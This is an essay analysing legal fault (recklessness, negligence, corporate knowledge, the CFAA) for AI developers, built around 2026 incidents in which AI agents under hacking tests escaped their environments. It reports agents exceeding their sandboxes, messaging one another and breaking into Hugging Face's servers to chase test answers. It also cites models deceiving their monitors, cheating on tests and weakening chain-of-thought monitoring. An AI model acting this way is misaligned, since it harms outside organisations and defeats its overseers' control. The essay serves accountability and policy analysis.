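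If no such precaution exists, somebody has to decide whether to delay or go ahead. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts don't work. He needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to arrive late because he was fixing the belts. Buchak concludes that when we decide for other people and don't know their attitudes to risk, we should be as cautious as any of them might reasonably want, which would favour delay. Clatterbuck and colleagues aren't convinced, because being deprived of a good outcome is also a loss. If the agent would speed up medical research, some patients may die because of the delay, although nobody will be able to identify them.

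It may not be possible to set a general threshold for recklessness, such as a rule that releasing a system with more than a 1% chance of disaster is always reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a related problem, how much risk an AI agent should take on its user's behalf. They imagine a developer offering a financial assistant that might invest all of a client's money in lottery tickets. They write that they can't state general conditions under which an agent's attitude to risk would make its developer reckless, because the answer depends on the stakes, the field and other factors.

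Ashton's objection to a single threshold holds for releases too. In the example the break-even probability is 0.4%, but it would be 4% if the possible loss were $5 billion. Legislatures set speed limits even though they know the right speed varies with the weather and the driver, because a crude number is easier to obey and enforce than a good principle. A regulator could set a maximum risk for AI releases for the same reason, but it would need a way to measure the risk, which this developer doesn't have.

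### Whether failing to notice a risk deserves blame

In the cases so far, the managers knew of some danger. Philosophers disagree about whether people deserve any blame for a danger they never noticed. Simons (2002), in *Dimensions of Negligence*, distinguishes between negligently creating a risk and negligently failing to foresee one. The disagreement is mainly about failing to foresee.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), hold that only conscious risk-taking is culpable. In one of their examples, parents start running a bath for a small child, get caught up with their dinner guests and forget about it, and the child drowns. The parents didn't choose to ignore the danger, because it wasn't in their minds when they should have gone back. The House of Lords took a similar view of the two boys. According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information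 by prosecution*, the Lords thought that convicting anyone, least of all a child, because of what somebody else would have noticed was neither moral nor just. An intermediate proposal would create a separate category of "heedlessness" for people who give no thought to an obvious risk. *The unresolved problem of recklessness* treats this as the older English rule under a new name.

H. L. A. Hart defended blame for inadvertence in a 1961 essay on negligence. He thought "I just didn't think" was a poor excuse from someone who could have thought. He asked whether the person failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether this person was capable of taking them. An 11-year-old might escape blame because he lacked that capacity, but a company with hundreds of engineers is much less likely to have lacked it.

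Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore (2011) examined five explanations of why people might be culpable for risks they didn't notice, and concluded that each works in some cases but none works in all. Two apply well to AI companies. A person may be to blame for an earlier choice that later kept him from noticing the danger, as when managers close a safety team and a year later nobody thinks of testing for break-ins. He may also be to blame for knowingly breaking a rule about precautions without thinking about what the rule is for. This would cover an engineer who knowingly skips a test that company procedures require, even if it never crossed his mind that anyone could get hurt.

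This disagreement matters less for unmeasured risks than it might seem. Alexander and Ferzan judge people by the risks they believe they are taking and their reasons for taking them, and those beliefs needn't be precise. They would also drop "substantial" as a separate requirement, because it is wrong to impose even a tiny risk on someone for a frivolous reason. Managers who think *q* is between 2% and 50% and skip the test to be ready for a trade show are culpable by Alexander and Ferzan's standard as well as Hart's.

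The two views differ when the managers are sincerely but foolishly confident. Suppose they have read the testers' report but are convinced that *q* is only 0.1%. If they were right, an immediate release would cost $7.5 million on average and testing first would cost $15.2 million, so they think they are making the sensible choice. Alexander and Ferzan would have to excuse them. Hart would say that they could have known better, since they had the report. Hart's answer seems better for a company, because overconfident managers are probably the most likely to release something dangerous. But Alexander and Ferzan are writing about who deserves punishment, and a civil court could make the company pay for the harm without deciding whether its managers deserve punishment.

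## What developers know when they release a model

Under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a manager who releases a model despite worrying about that risk can be reckless, but one who is too confident to see it cannot. In 2026, leaders and employees of AI companies spoke publicly about their worries, and several lawsuits now quote them. Most of these remarks were about AI as a whole, and only a few were about a particular model.

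An AI developer can know that AI in general may be catastrophic, that models of a certain type fail in a certain way, or that the model it is about to release fails that way. The managers of a drug company can similarly know that new drugs sometimes kill people, that drugs of one class tend to damage the liver, or that their own new pill damaged the livers of four patients last month. Even the most careful company knows that new drugs can kill. A manager who had read about the four patients and sold the pill without a warning would be much harder to excuse than one who knew only that.

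### Fears about AI in general

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a 25% chance that AI development would lead to disastrous outcomes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2015, years before his company sold a model, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Neither man was talking about a product, and Amodei's figure depends on what every developer does, not just Anthropic.

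Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked for the US government, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes "a meaningful risk" that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 11.5% over the second and third years if the first passes safely, so he expects the danger to grow. He called the numbers subjective beliefs and didn't claim to have a model that produces precise estimates.

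Others have since made Christiano's statement sound more like an accusation. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* describes a court motion that quotes him, and reports him as saying that OpenAI isn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His statement was about "the AI industry in general, including OpenAI", and he added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's own safety practices.

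Christiano's 4% is hard to apply to one company because it covers the whole industry, and he doesn't spread the risk evenly. He is worried mainly about companies that automate their own AI research and produce superintelligence within months. A company that sells a chatbot for filling in tax forms contributes almost nothing to that danger. His estimate would be more useful against a developer that was automating its research and later claimed that nobody could have foreseen the result. If developers carried out 20 major training runs and releases next year and each did contribute equally, each would have a 0.2% chance of causing the catastrophe. Christiano thinks most people could die if it happens, so a court that weighed severity along with probability, as Colorado's did in the skiing case, could easily call 0.2% substantial.

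*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a speech that month in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train models without a strong case that people can keep them under control. Since a director of the foundation believes the risk is 4%, a lawyer could argue that OpenAI is knowingly taking a risk its own leaders consider unacceptable. Altman could answer that the 4% covers the whole industry, that OpenAI is trying to reduce it, and that a court must decide for itself what is justifiable. His speech would hurt OpenAI more if a model it trained later did serious harm and nobody there could produce the strong case he had asked for.

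### Known weaknesses and particular models

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes how two ways of training a model to behave well can fail. Developers can reward good behaviour during training, but the model may not carry it over to situations it never met there. Or they can start with a model that already thinks acceptably, but training it to achieve very hard objectives can teach it to bend its good-sounding thoughts to fit the goal.

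OpenAI checks whether this training has worked mainly by monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that the company's evaluations show that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

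This weakness affects a whole class of models, and others in the industry knew about it too. By August, Anthropic and Meta had separately reported that their models had escaped from test environments in much the same way as OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, an Anthropic researcher, as saying that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that more senior employees are more concerned. If Marks is right about the senior employees, their concern matters legally because their knowledge is the easiest to attribute to the company.

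Tom's Hardware also mentions tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating in September, six of which OpenAI had described in public reports. With so many incidents, it is hard to claim that misbehaviour by these models is a surprise. But the total doesn't show how often they misbehave or how badly. For example, 30,000 incidents in three billion runs would be a rate of one in 100,000, and most of them might be trivial. The companies were also still investigating, so they may not have known what many of the incidents involved.

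The best evidence about a particular model comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It also admitted that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools, concentrating instead on the runs it considered most dangerous.

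OpenAI had therefore identified a possible danger and a gap in its defences, but it published these findings along with what it was doing about them. It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A prosecutor trying to show that OpenAI had consciously disregarded the danger in August would have to explain both the disclosure and these measures.

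In September the company paused again. According to OpenAI's own report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, an agent in training got onto the live internet on 20 September through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. It explained that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI did not give the government websites as the reason for the pause, though the headline of Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, might suggest that they were.

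Some people inside the companies fear that particular models are already too dangerous to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two of their worries. Training that rewards models for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and the most advanced internal models reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. These worries come closer to knowledge of a specific defect than anything the executives said in public. But the sources are anonymous and disagree about whether developers can fix the problem or should stop training.

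These fears also apply to models that are never released. In August, Anthropic reported that its staff made heavy use of "Model 2", which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A developer that uses a model internally has still decided to run it, and what the developer knew when it made that decision would matter if the model attacked somebody's computers. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

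### What the developers can say in reply

Developers can reply that giving a general warning doesn't show they knew of a specific defect. The head of a ferry company who says that ferries sometimes sink has not admitted that his own ship has a hole. This is a good answer to anyone who quotes Amodei's 25% figure as proof that a particular release was reckless.

Saying that a developer knew of no defect is a weaker answer to anyone who quotes Pachocki, because a person can be aware of a risk without knowing of a defect. Suppose the head of a ferry company says that nobody in the industry has a reliable way of finding holes in ships, and that his own method is getting worse. He knows that the ship sailing tomorrow could have a hole he has missed, so he needs a reason for letting it sail. Pachocki's reason is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI.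 He calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warns in the same essay that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

A second reply is that the developers believe in their safeguards. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. In August the company held that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes. Under the *Model Penal Code*, managers who sincerely but mistakenly believe that their safeguards work are negligent at most.

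Few people believe that a safeguard works every time. Suppose managers think that an agent would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster without safeguards, and that the safeguards would stop 99% of disasters. They then believe they are accepting a 0.05% risk. If the safeguards actually stop only 60%, the risk is 2%. The managers may have been negligent about the difference, but they can be reckless only about the 0.05% they knew of.

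OpenAI's mistaken safety case is probably closer to negligence than to recklessness, if it was a failure of care at all, because the company seems to have believed that its network restrictions worked. It could not claim that belief if a model escaped again through the same gap. The break-in at Hugging Face had already shown that OpenAI's models could get out of a test, so a jury might ask why anyone still assumed the restrictions worked.

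The developers' best argument is that using their public warnings against them would discourage candour. American federal courts generally let a plaintiff use an employee's statements about matters within his job as evidence against his employer. If courts also treated public warnings as confessions, company lawyers would tell executives to stop giving them. A company whose chief scientist kept quiet about the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring would then look better in court than OpenAI, although it would be in the same position and the public would know less.

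Courts could avoid most of this harm by treating general warnings differently from evidence about a particular release. A general warning can rebut a developer's claim that nobody could have foreseen a type of harm, which is usually a question about negligence. To prove recklessness, a plaintiff should have to produce evidence more specific to the release, such as a test report that somebody read before approving the release. Executives could then talk about extinction without admitting anything about a particular product, and public silence would not protect a company from its own test reports.

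### Whose knowledge counts

A test report shows what its readers knew, but the defendant is usually a company. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two ways courts have dealt with this. Under *respondeat superior*, a company is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs. Under senior-officer attribution, a court treats the intent of high-level officials as the company's own. The US Supreme Court extended *respondeat superior* to crimes in 1909, so a company can be guilty of a federal offence because of what a fairly junior employee did and knew.

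The *Model Penal Code* requires more for most serious offences. The board, or a manager senior enough to represent the company's policy, must have taken part in the offence, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it.

California has a similar rule for punitive damages. Under section 3294 of its Civil Code, a victim must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or "managing agent" must have acted with that state of mind, or authorised or ratified the conduct. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the state's Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with enough independent authority that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. It held that an employee who managed eight shops with at least 65 workers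 qualified.

Altman is an officer, and Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, would probably count at least as a managing agent. Christiano's status is less clear, because he is a director of the OpenAI Foundation but only a non-voting observer on the board of the company that builds the models. He also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across both organisations. A commenter on his post quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that lets this committee halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds permit it. He therefore shares power over releases without being an officer of the company. The anonymous employees who talked to Mills may have no such power, in which case their fears would count towards punitive damages mainly if they had told somebody who did.

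Sometimes nobody at a company knows the whole danger, but several people each know part of it. Some courts combine what the employees know and attribute it to the company. In a 1987 case, a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank didn't report the withdrawals as the law required. A federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Courts have been more reluctant to establish a guilty state of mind this way, because it isn't obvious that a company is reckless when each of its employees is innocent.

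In the table below, an AI agent deletes a hospital's records and a patient dies.

| Who knew that the agent deletes records | Compensation for negligence | Punitive damages in California | Reckless offence under the *Model Penal Code* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A junior tester, who told nobody | Likely, if a careful company would have made sure he reported it | No | No |
| Three teams, each of which knew only part of the problem | Likely, if somebody should have put the parts together | Unlikely | Unlikely |
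| The head of the product, who sets release policy and ignored the tester's report | Yes | Possible | Possible |

### A formula for what a company knows

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* proposes measuring a company's knowledge instead of looking for it in somebody's head. The idea is that a company knows a fact if it can establish it quickly and reliably from its own records. Each method of finding the fact gets a score:

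score = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*T*₀)

Here *T* is the expected time or cost of the search, *T*₀ is a reference value that depends on the context, and *e* is the chance of an error in retrieving the records, summarising them or checking the answer. The company's score is the score of its best method. The company counts as knowing the fact if its score is above a threshold, which may vary with the stakes.

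Suppose the tester's report about deleted records is unread among 30,000 others. An AI search could find it in one minute, with error rates of 5% for retrieval, 4% for the summary and 3% for the check. If the errors are independent, the search succeeds about 88% of the time. With a reference time of one hour, the score is 0.87. If the threshold is 0.8, the company knows about the deletions even though nobody ran the search. If its staff needed 120 hours to read the reports by hand, the score would be below 0.01 however carefully they read.

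The score would be a useful measure of what a company *should* have known. A company that sells AI search tools can't easily excuse itself by saying it had too many incident reports to read. But the managers who never ran the search weren't aware of the deletions, so courts that used the score to prove recklessness would be treating a negligent company as reckless. The formula also requires someone to choose what to search for, and nobody may think to search for a new kind of failure.

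The paper notes that, mathematically, better search technology can only raise a company's score or leave it unchanged. This creates another problem, because a company that wanted to count as knowing less under the law could keep bad records.

### The incentive not to look

Any rule that punishes companies for what they know gives them some reason to avoid finding out. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends so heavily on developers to discover and understand these risks. He thinks no change to liability rules can fully solve the problem, and calls liability after the event "in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing AI.

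Strict liability would remove only part of the incentive not to investigate, because an investigation can also show that the company's model caused the harm, and punitive damages could still depend on what managers knew. The rule about managing agents also gives a company an incentive to keep bad news from its officers, so that they remain innocent. Company law partly counters this, because the *Caremark* line of cases in Delaware requires directors to maintain a reasonable system for information to reach the board. But directors owe that duty to the company and its shareholders, so an injured stranger can't sue for a breach.

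It is hard to tell how much these incentives affect AI companies in practice. In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Blumenthal (2026) alleged that the company was making changes that would make abuse harder to detect and similar investigations harder to carry out. He also asked about an OpenAI employee's remark to *Time* about related incidents inside the company. However, OpenAI extended its monitoring in August at considerable expense, evidently more worried about another break-in than about creating evidence. Its staff now aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem, so the company will have many more records of what it knew and when.

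Courts have long used the doctrine of wilful blindness against people who avoid knowledge. In 2011, the US Supreme Court applied it to a company that had copied a competitor's deep fryer. The company hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him about the copying. The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. An AI company that hired outside testers and hid the most alarming logs from them would be in a similar position.

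Wilful blindness applies only when managers strongly suspect a flaw. Managers who see a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw don't believe it is highly probable, and managers who have never considered the matter haven't deliberately avoided learning about it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* would make wilful blindness easier to prove by using the cost of a search as evidence. If a search costs a few cents, a company that decides against it probably isn't trying to save money. The decision could show that managers wanted not to know, but not that they strongly suspected a flaw.

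### Duties to disclose and outsiders with inside access

Governments can also require companies to report incidents. Altman asked the Security Council for rapid incident reporting, and Amodei asked for international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Reporting duties make it harder for a company to hide the incidents it detects, but they also give it another reason to detect few unless the law requires it to monitor for them.

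Aviation has dealt with this by rewarding disclosure. An American pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Lawmakers could similarly spare AI developers fines or punitive damages for dangers that they report promptly and fix. Victims could still claim compensation. Lawmakers would need to consider whether to keep the exception for accidents, since an AI company may discover a danger only after its model has harmed somebody.

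Another answer is to let outsiders investigate. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to assess how its models had behaved. That inquiry covered a single event. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with an arrangement, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each examine an agreed part of its work. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

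These arrangements make it less useful for a company to avoid looking for a flaw, because an evaluator may find it anyway. They also create a dated record, so once METR has told an officer of Anthropic that a model does something dangerous, he can't later claim he didn't know. If METR has not yet told anyone, its knowledge probably doesn't count as Anthropic's, since METR doesn't act on the company's behalf. An officer who suspected that a report contained bad news and refused to open it would risk a finding of wilful blindness.

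The agreed scope of OpenAI's assessments is a weakness, because a company can leave its worst suspicions out of it. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners also has an important flaw, because examiners have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave, while METR is inside Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic would have a strong reason to withdraw that invitation if a report might cost it billions of dollars in court.

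## The July 2026 intrusions by AI models under test

In one case, the public already has much of the evidence an inside evaluator might collect. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its models had broken into three other organisations. Both companies published accounts, and OpenAI's includes what its staff had noticed beforehand.

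### What the companies reported

OpenAI's test had 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" the safeguards it uses in released products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these tasks escaped their isolated environment and looked for the answers elsewhere. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to a later lawsuit. Many of the agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's grading program didn't make, so the attack was pointless even as a way to cheat.

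IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests.

The table below follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
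|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Reached the internet without permission and left messages for each other | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded an internal service they had taken over | Responders took the service offline and blocked the routes they had found |
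| 7 July | Started on the hacking tasks again | Staff resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody stopped them |
| 19–21 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | A security alert led staff to the break-in, and OpenAI disclosed it |

Anthropic announced the results of its review of 141,006 test runs on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) explains that the tests told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that ran the tests with it, knew about the error. In the most serious case, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database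 with several hundred rows.

### Why neither label settles it

The intrusions were accidents in the sense that nobody at either company wanted to attack these organisations, so they were not misuse. But OpenAI's staff had chosen to test hacking agents without the usual safeguards, and calling the intrusions accidents does not settle whether that choice was sensible.

A shooting range is a useful comparison. The instructor wants people to fire live ammunition, because blanks would not show how well they shoot. If a bullet clears the back wall and hits a passer-by, the instructor may still be at fault even though nobody intended it. That depends partly on how high the wall was, whether anybody was watching, and whether someone had already found bullets in the road.

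The finer categories in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* don't settle the matter either. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like misalignment, because some of OpenAI's agents recognised that they were attacking a real company, and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking" and refused to join in. Anthropic's cases look more like mistakes. According to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*, the company found that its models had done what the test asked, in most cases wrongly believing that the targets were simulated. OpenAI's models therefore behaved worse, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was more careless, because its agents had to defeat a barrier, whereas Anthropic's machines were already online.

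### What each grade of fault would need

To prove purpose, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI wanted the models to break into Hugging Face. Staff told the models to hack, but only targets in the test. To prove knowledge, the prosecutor would have to show that someone was practically certain the models would attack an outsider. A manager's message from 7 July saying that the models were bound to get out again and hack somebody would be such evidence, but OpenAI has published nothing like that.

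Recklessness is more plausible. It requires that someone was aware of a substantial risk that the agents would attack outsiders and let the tests continue without a good reason. Some staff knew in May that agents could reach the internet, and others knew in June that the hacking test was behind the suspicious activity. But OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled the July response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. If so, people at the company knew separate facts that pointed to the danger, but perhaps nobody senior connected them, and courts are reluctant to find recklessness in that situation.

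The repairs also help OpenAI, because staff who believed they had closed the gap were not consciously disregarding it. A prosecutor would ask how they had checked that it was closed. They finished the repairs on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

Negligence requires only that a careful developer would have done better. OpenAI came close to admitting this in its blog post, where it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". A plaintiff's lawyer would certainly quote that wording. The technical report OpenAI published the same day uses "could have" instead of "should have".

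OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the safeguards that block hacking, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. It is harder to see why OpenAI didn't monitor the agents' written reasoning during the test, as it already did for many other uses. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, that system includes improvements made with the benefit of hindsight, so a jury should ask what the version available in early July would have caught.

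OpenAI's best defence is that it had tested the isolated environment and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. This defence is good for the first escape in May but weaker for July, when OpenAI already had evidence that its agents could find such flaws.

Anthropic knew less, so recklessness would be hard to prove, though negligence would be easier. An engineer can find out in a minute whether a machine is online, and a developer that tells a hacking agent it has no internet access ought to make sure this is true. Anthropic's partner might share the blame, but Anthropic said it was planning its remedies as if it alone were responsible.

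### The federal hacking law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its section 1030(a)(5) contains three offences, each combining a state of mind about the defendant's act with another about the damage.

| Clause | What the defendant did | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | Knowingly caused the transmission of a program, code or command | Intentional |
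| (B) | Intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation | Reckless |
| (C) | Intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation | None required, but there must also be a loss |

A "protected computer" is in practice almost any computer connected to the internet. Clause (B) fits a teenager who breaks into a hospital's network to look around and crashes it, because he meant to get in and was reckless about the crash. But if OpenAI's staff were reckless, it was about whether the agents would get into somebody's computers at all, and clause (B) doesn't cover that because it requires intentional access. Clause (A) doesn't mention access, but it requires somebody to have intended the damage.

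A law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026) rates the chances of a case higher, suggesting that a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a restricted connection to the outside. That fairly describes recklessness, but the prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access.

The analysis relies on two precedents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further instructions from him. In a 2021 case about Porsche, a court let a claim go ahead over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car. Both cases show that a defendant can be liable for unintended damage. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to update its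 customers' cars, so neither case establishes liability for unintended access.

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, who would not bring a CFAA charge under the present law. It also describes the department's policy, which requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. On 11 July, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known there was any access.

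In June, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but they still have to prove the same elements of the offence.

### Whether the agents' conduct counts as the company's

The problem of intent would disappear if courts treated the agents as employees, because a company is normally responsible for what its employees do and know at work. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession. Some agents recognised that their actions were unauthorised.

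Weil, whose general case for strict liability rests partly on this incident, agrees that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done it. But an AI system isn't an employee or a legal person, so he thinks OpenAI can't be held liable on that basis. If the law did treat AI systems as having duties, he would apply the distinction that makes a nightclub liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resemble the first bouncer because they were pursuing the test score that OpenAI had set as their goal.

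Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, also doubts that courts are ready to find intent in something that isn't human, according to The Straits Times. He and Calo think a civil case has more potential. Tokson described a choice between strict liability and a negligence inquiry into whether the harm was foreseeable or "just sort of an unavoidable accident". He thinks judges and juries could apply the existing standard of care for product design, although no earlier case involves an AI agent that escaped and hacked people.

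Weil is less hopeful about a negligence claim. He thinks Hugging Face's strongest argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably in relaxing the safeguards, but he isn't sure the decision was unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew and the value of the test. He wrote this in July, before OpenAI disclosed the warnings from May and June. Hugging Face could now make the better argument that OpenAI should have investigated those warnings properly before it resumed the tests. It might still have trouble recovering the cost of its cleanup, because negligence law mostly doesn't cover purely financial loss.

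California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without this law, OpenAI might have argued that the agents' own decisions broke the chain of causation, as a user's decision sometimes does.

AB 316 prevents developers such as OpenAI from using "the AI did it" as a defense, but they can still argue that they took reasonable care or that the harm was unforeseeable. The law doesn't create strict liability or attribute the agents' state of mind to the company. If a claim requires knowledge, the plaintiff still has to prove that somebody at the company knew. The law applies to civil claims by injured people, so it would not affect a federal prosecution.

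### When a surprise becomes a known risk

On 21 July, OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". That was true as far as OpenAI knew, but Anthropic's earliest intrusion had happened unnoticed in April. OpenAI's own agents had also reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to the complaint that California later filed. The order in which people discovered the intrusions therefore matters more than the order in which the intrusions happened. Anthropic discovered its April intrusion on 24 July, so that intrusion can't show that its staff were reckless in May, though it may show that they should have read their logs sooner.

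The disclosures made it much harder for developers to argue that they could not have foreseen such intrusions. Calo said that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". That is enough for negligence, because a reasonable developer would read about OpenAI's escape and check its own tests. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A competitor that kept testing without checking would have struggled to justify it.

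Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks only the first organisation could say it didn't know its models might do this, and that after several incidents, another incident would be "at a minimum knowing". This is probably too strong, because knowledge means practical certainty, not just awareness that something has happened before.

Anthropic's count of three incidents in 141,006 runs shows when he would be right. If Anthropic repeated all those runs with the same configuration error, it should expect about three more incidents. If incidents are independent, the chance of at least one would be about 95%, rising to 99.8% after two such repetitions. A developer that knew these odds and changed nothing would come close to acting knowingly in the legal sense, even though each run is very unlikely to cause harm. But Anthropic stopped the tests, and once a developer has fixed the error,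 the old rate no longer applies. It then matters how much reason the developer had to trust the fix.

Lawyers will also disagree about how similar an earlier event must be to make a later harm foreseeable. By late May, OpenAI's staff knew that agents could get onto the internet, which is not the same as knowing they would attack another company. OpenAI could argue that the attack was a new kind of harm. A plaintiff could answer that an attack on somebody's computers is the most obvious result when a hacking agent gets out of a hacking test. The plaintiff has the better argument, at least for negligence, which requires the victim to show only that the general type of harm was foreseeable.

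The incidents continued after July. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported on a fourth case at Anthropic in September. The escape that led OpenAI to pause its training followed on 20 September. California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Under OpenAI's August plan, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this was one of those alerts and California is right about the delay, OpenAI failed to follow a rule it had written in response to the Hugging Face incident.

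OpenAI had strengthened its security since the summer and apparently trusted the new safeguards, so this escape still looks more like negligence than recklessness. A developer that closes the gap it finds after each incident can remain merely negligent for some time. After enough failed repairs, though, its managers must realise that more gaps probably remain, and it becomes hard to believe that they sincerely trust the latest repair.

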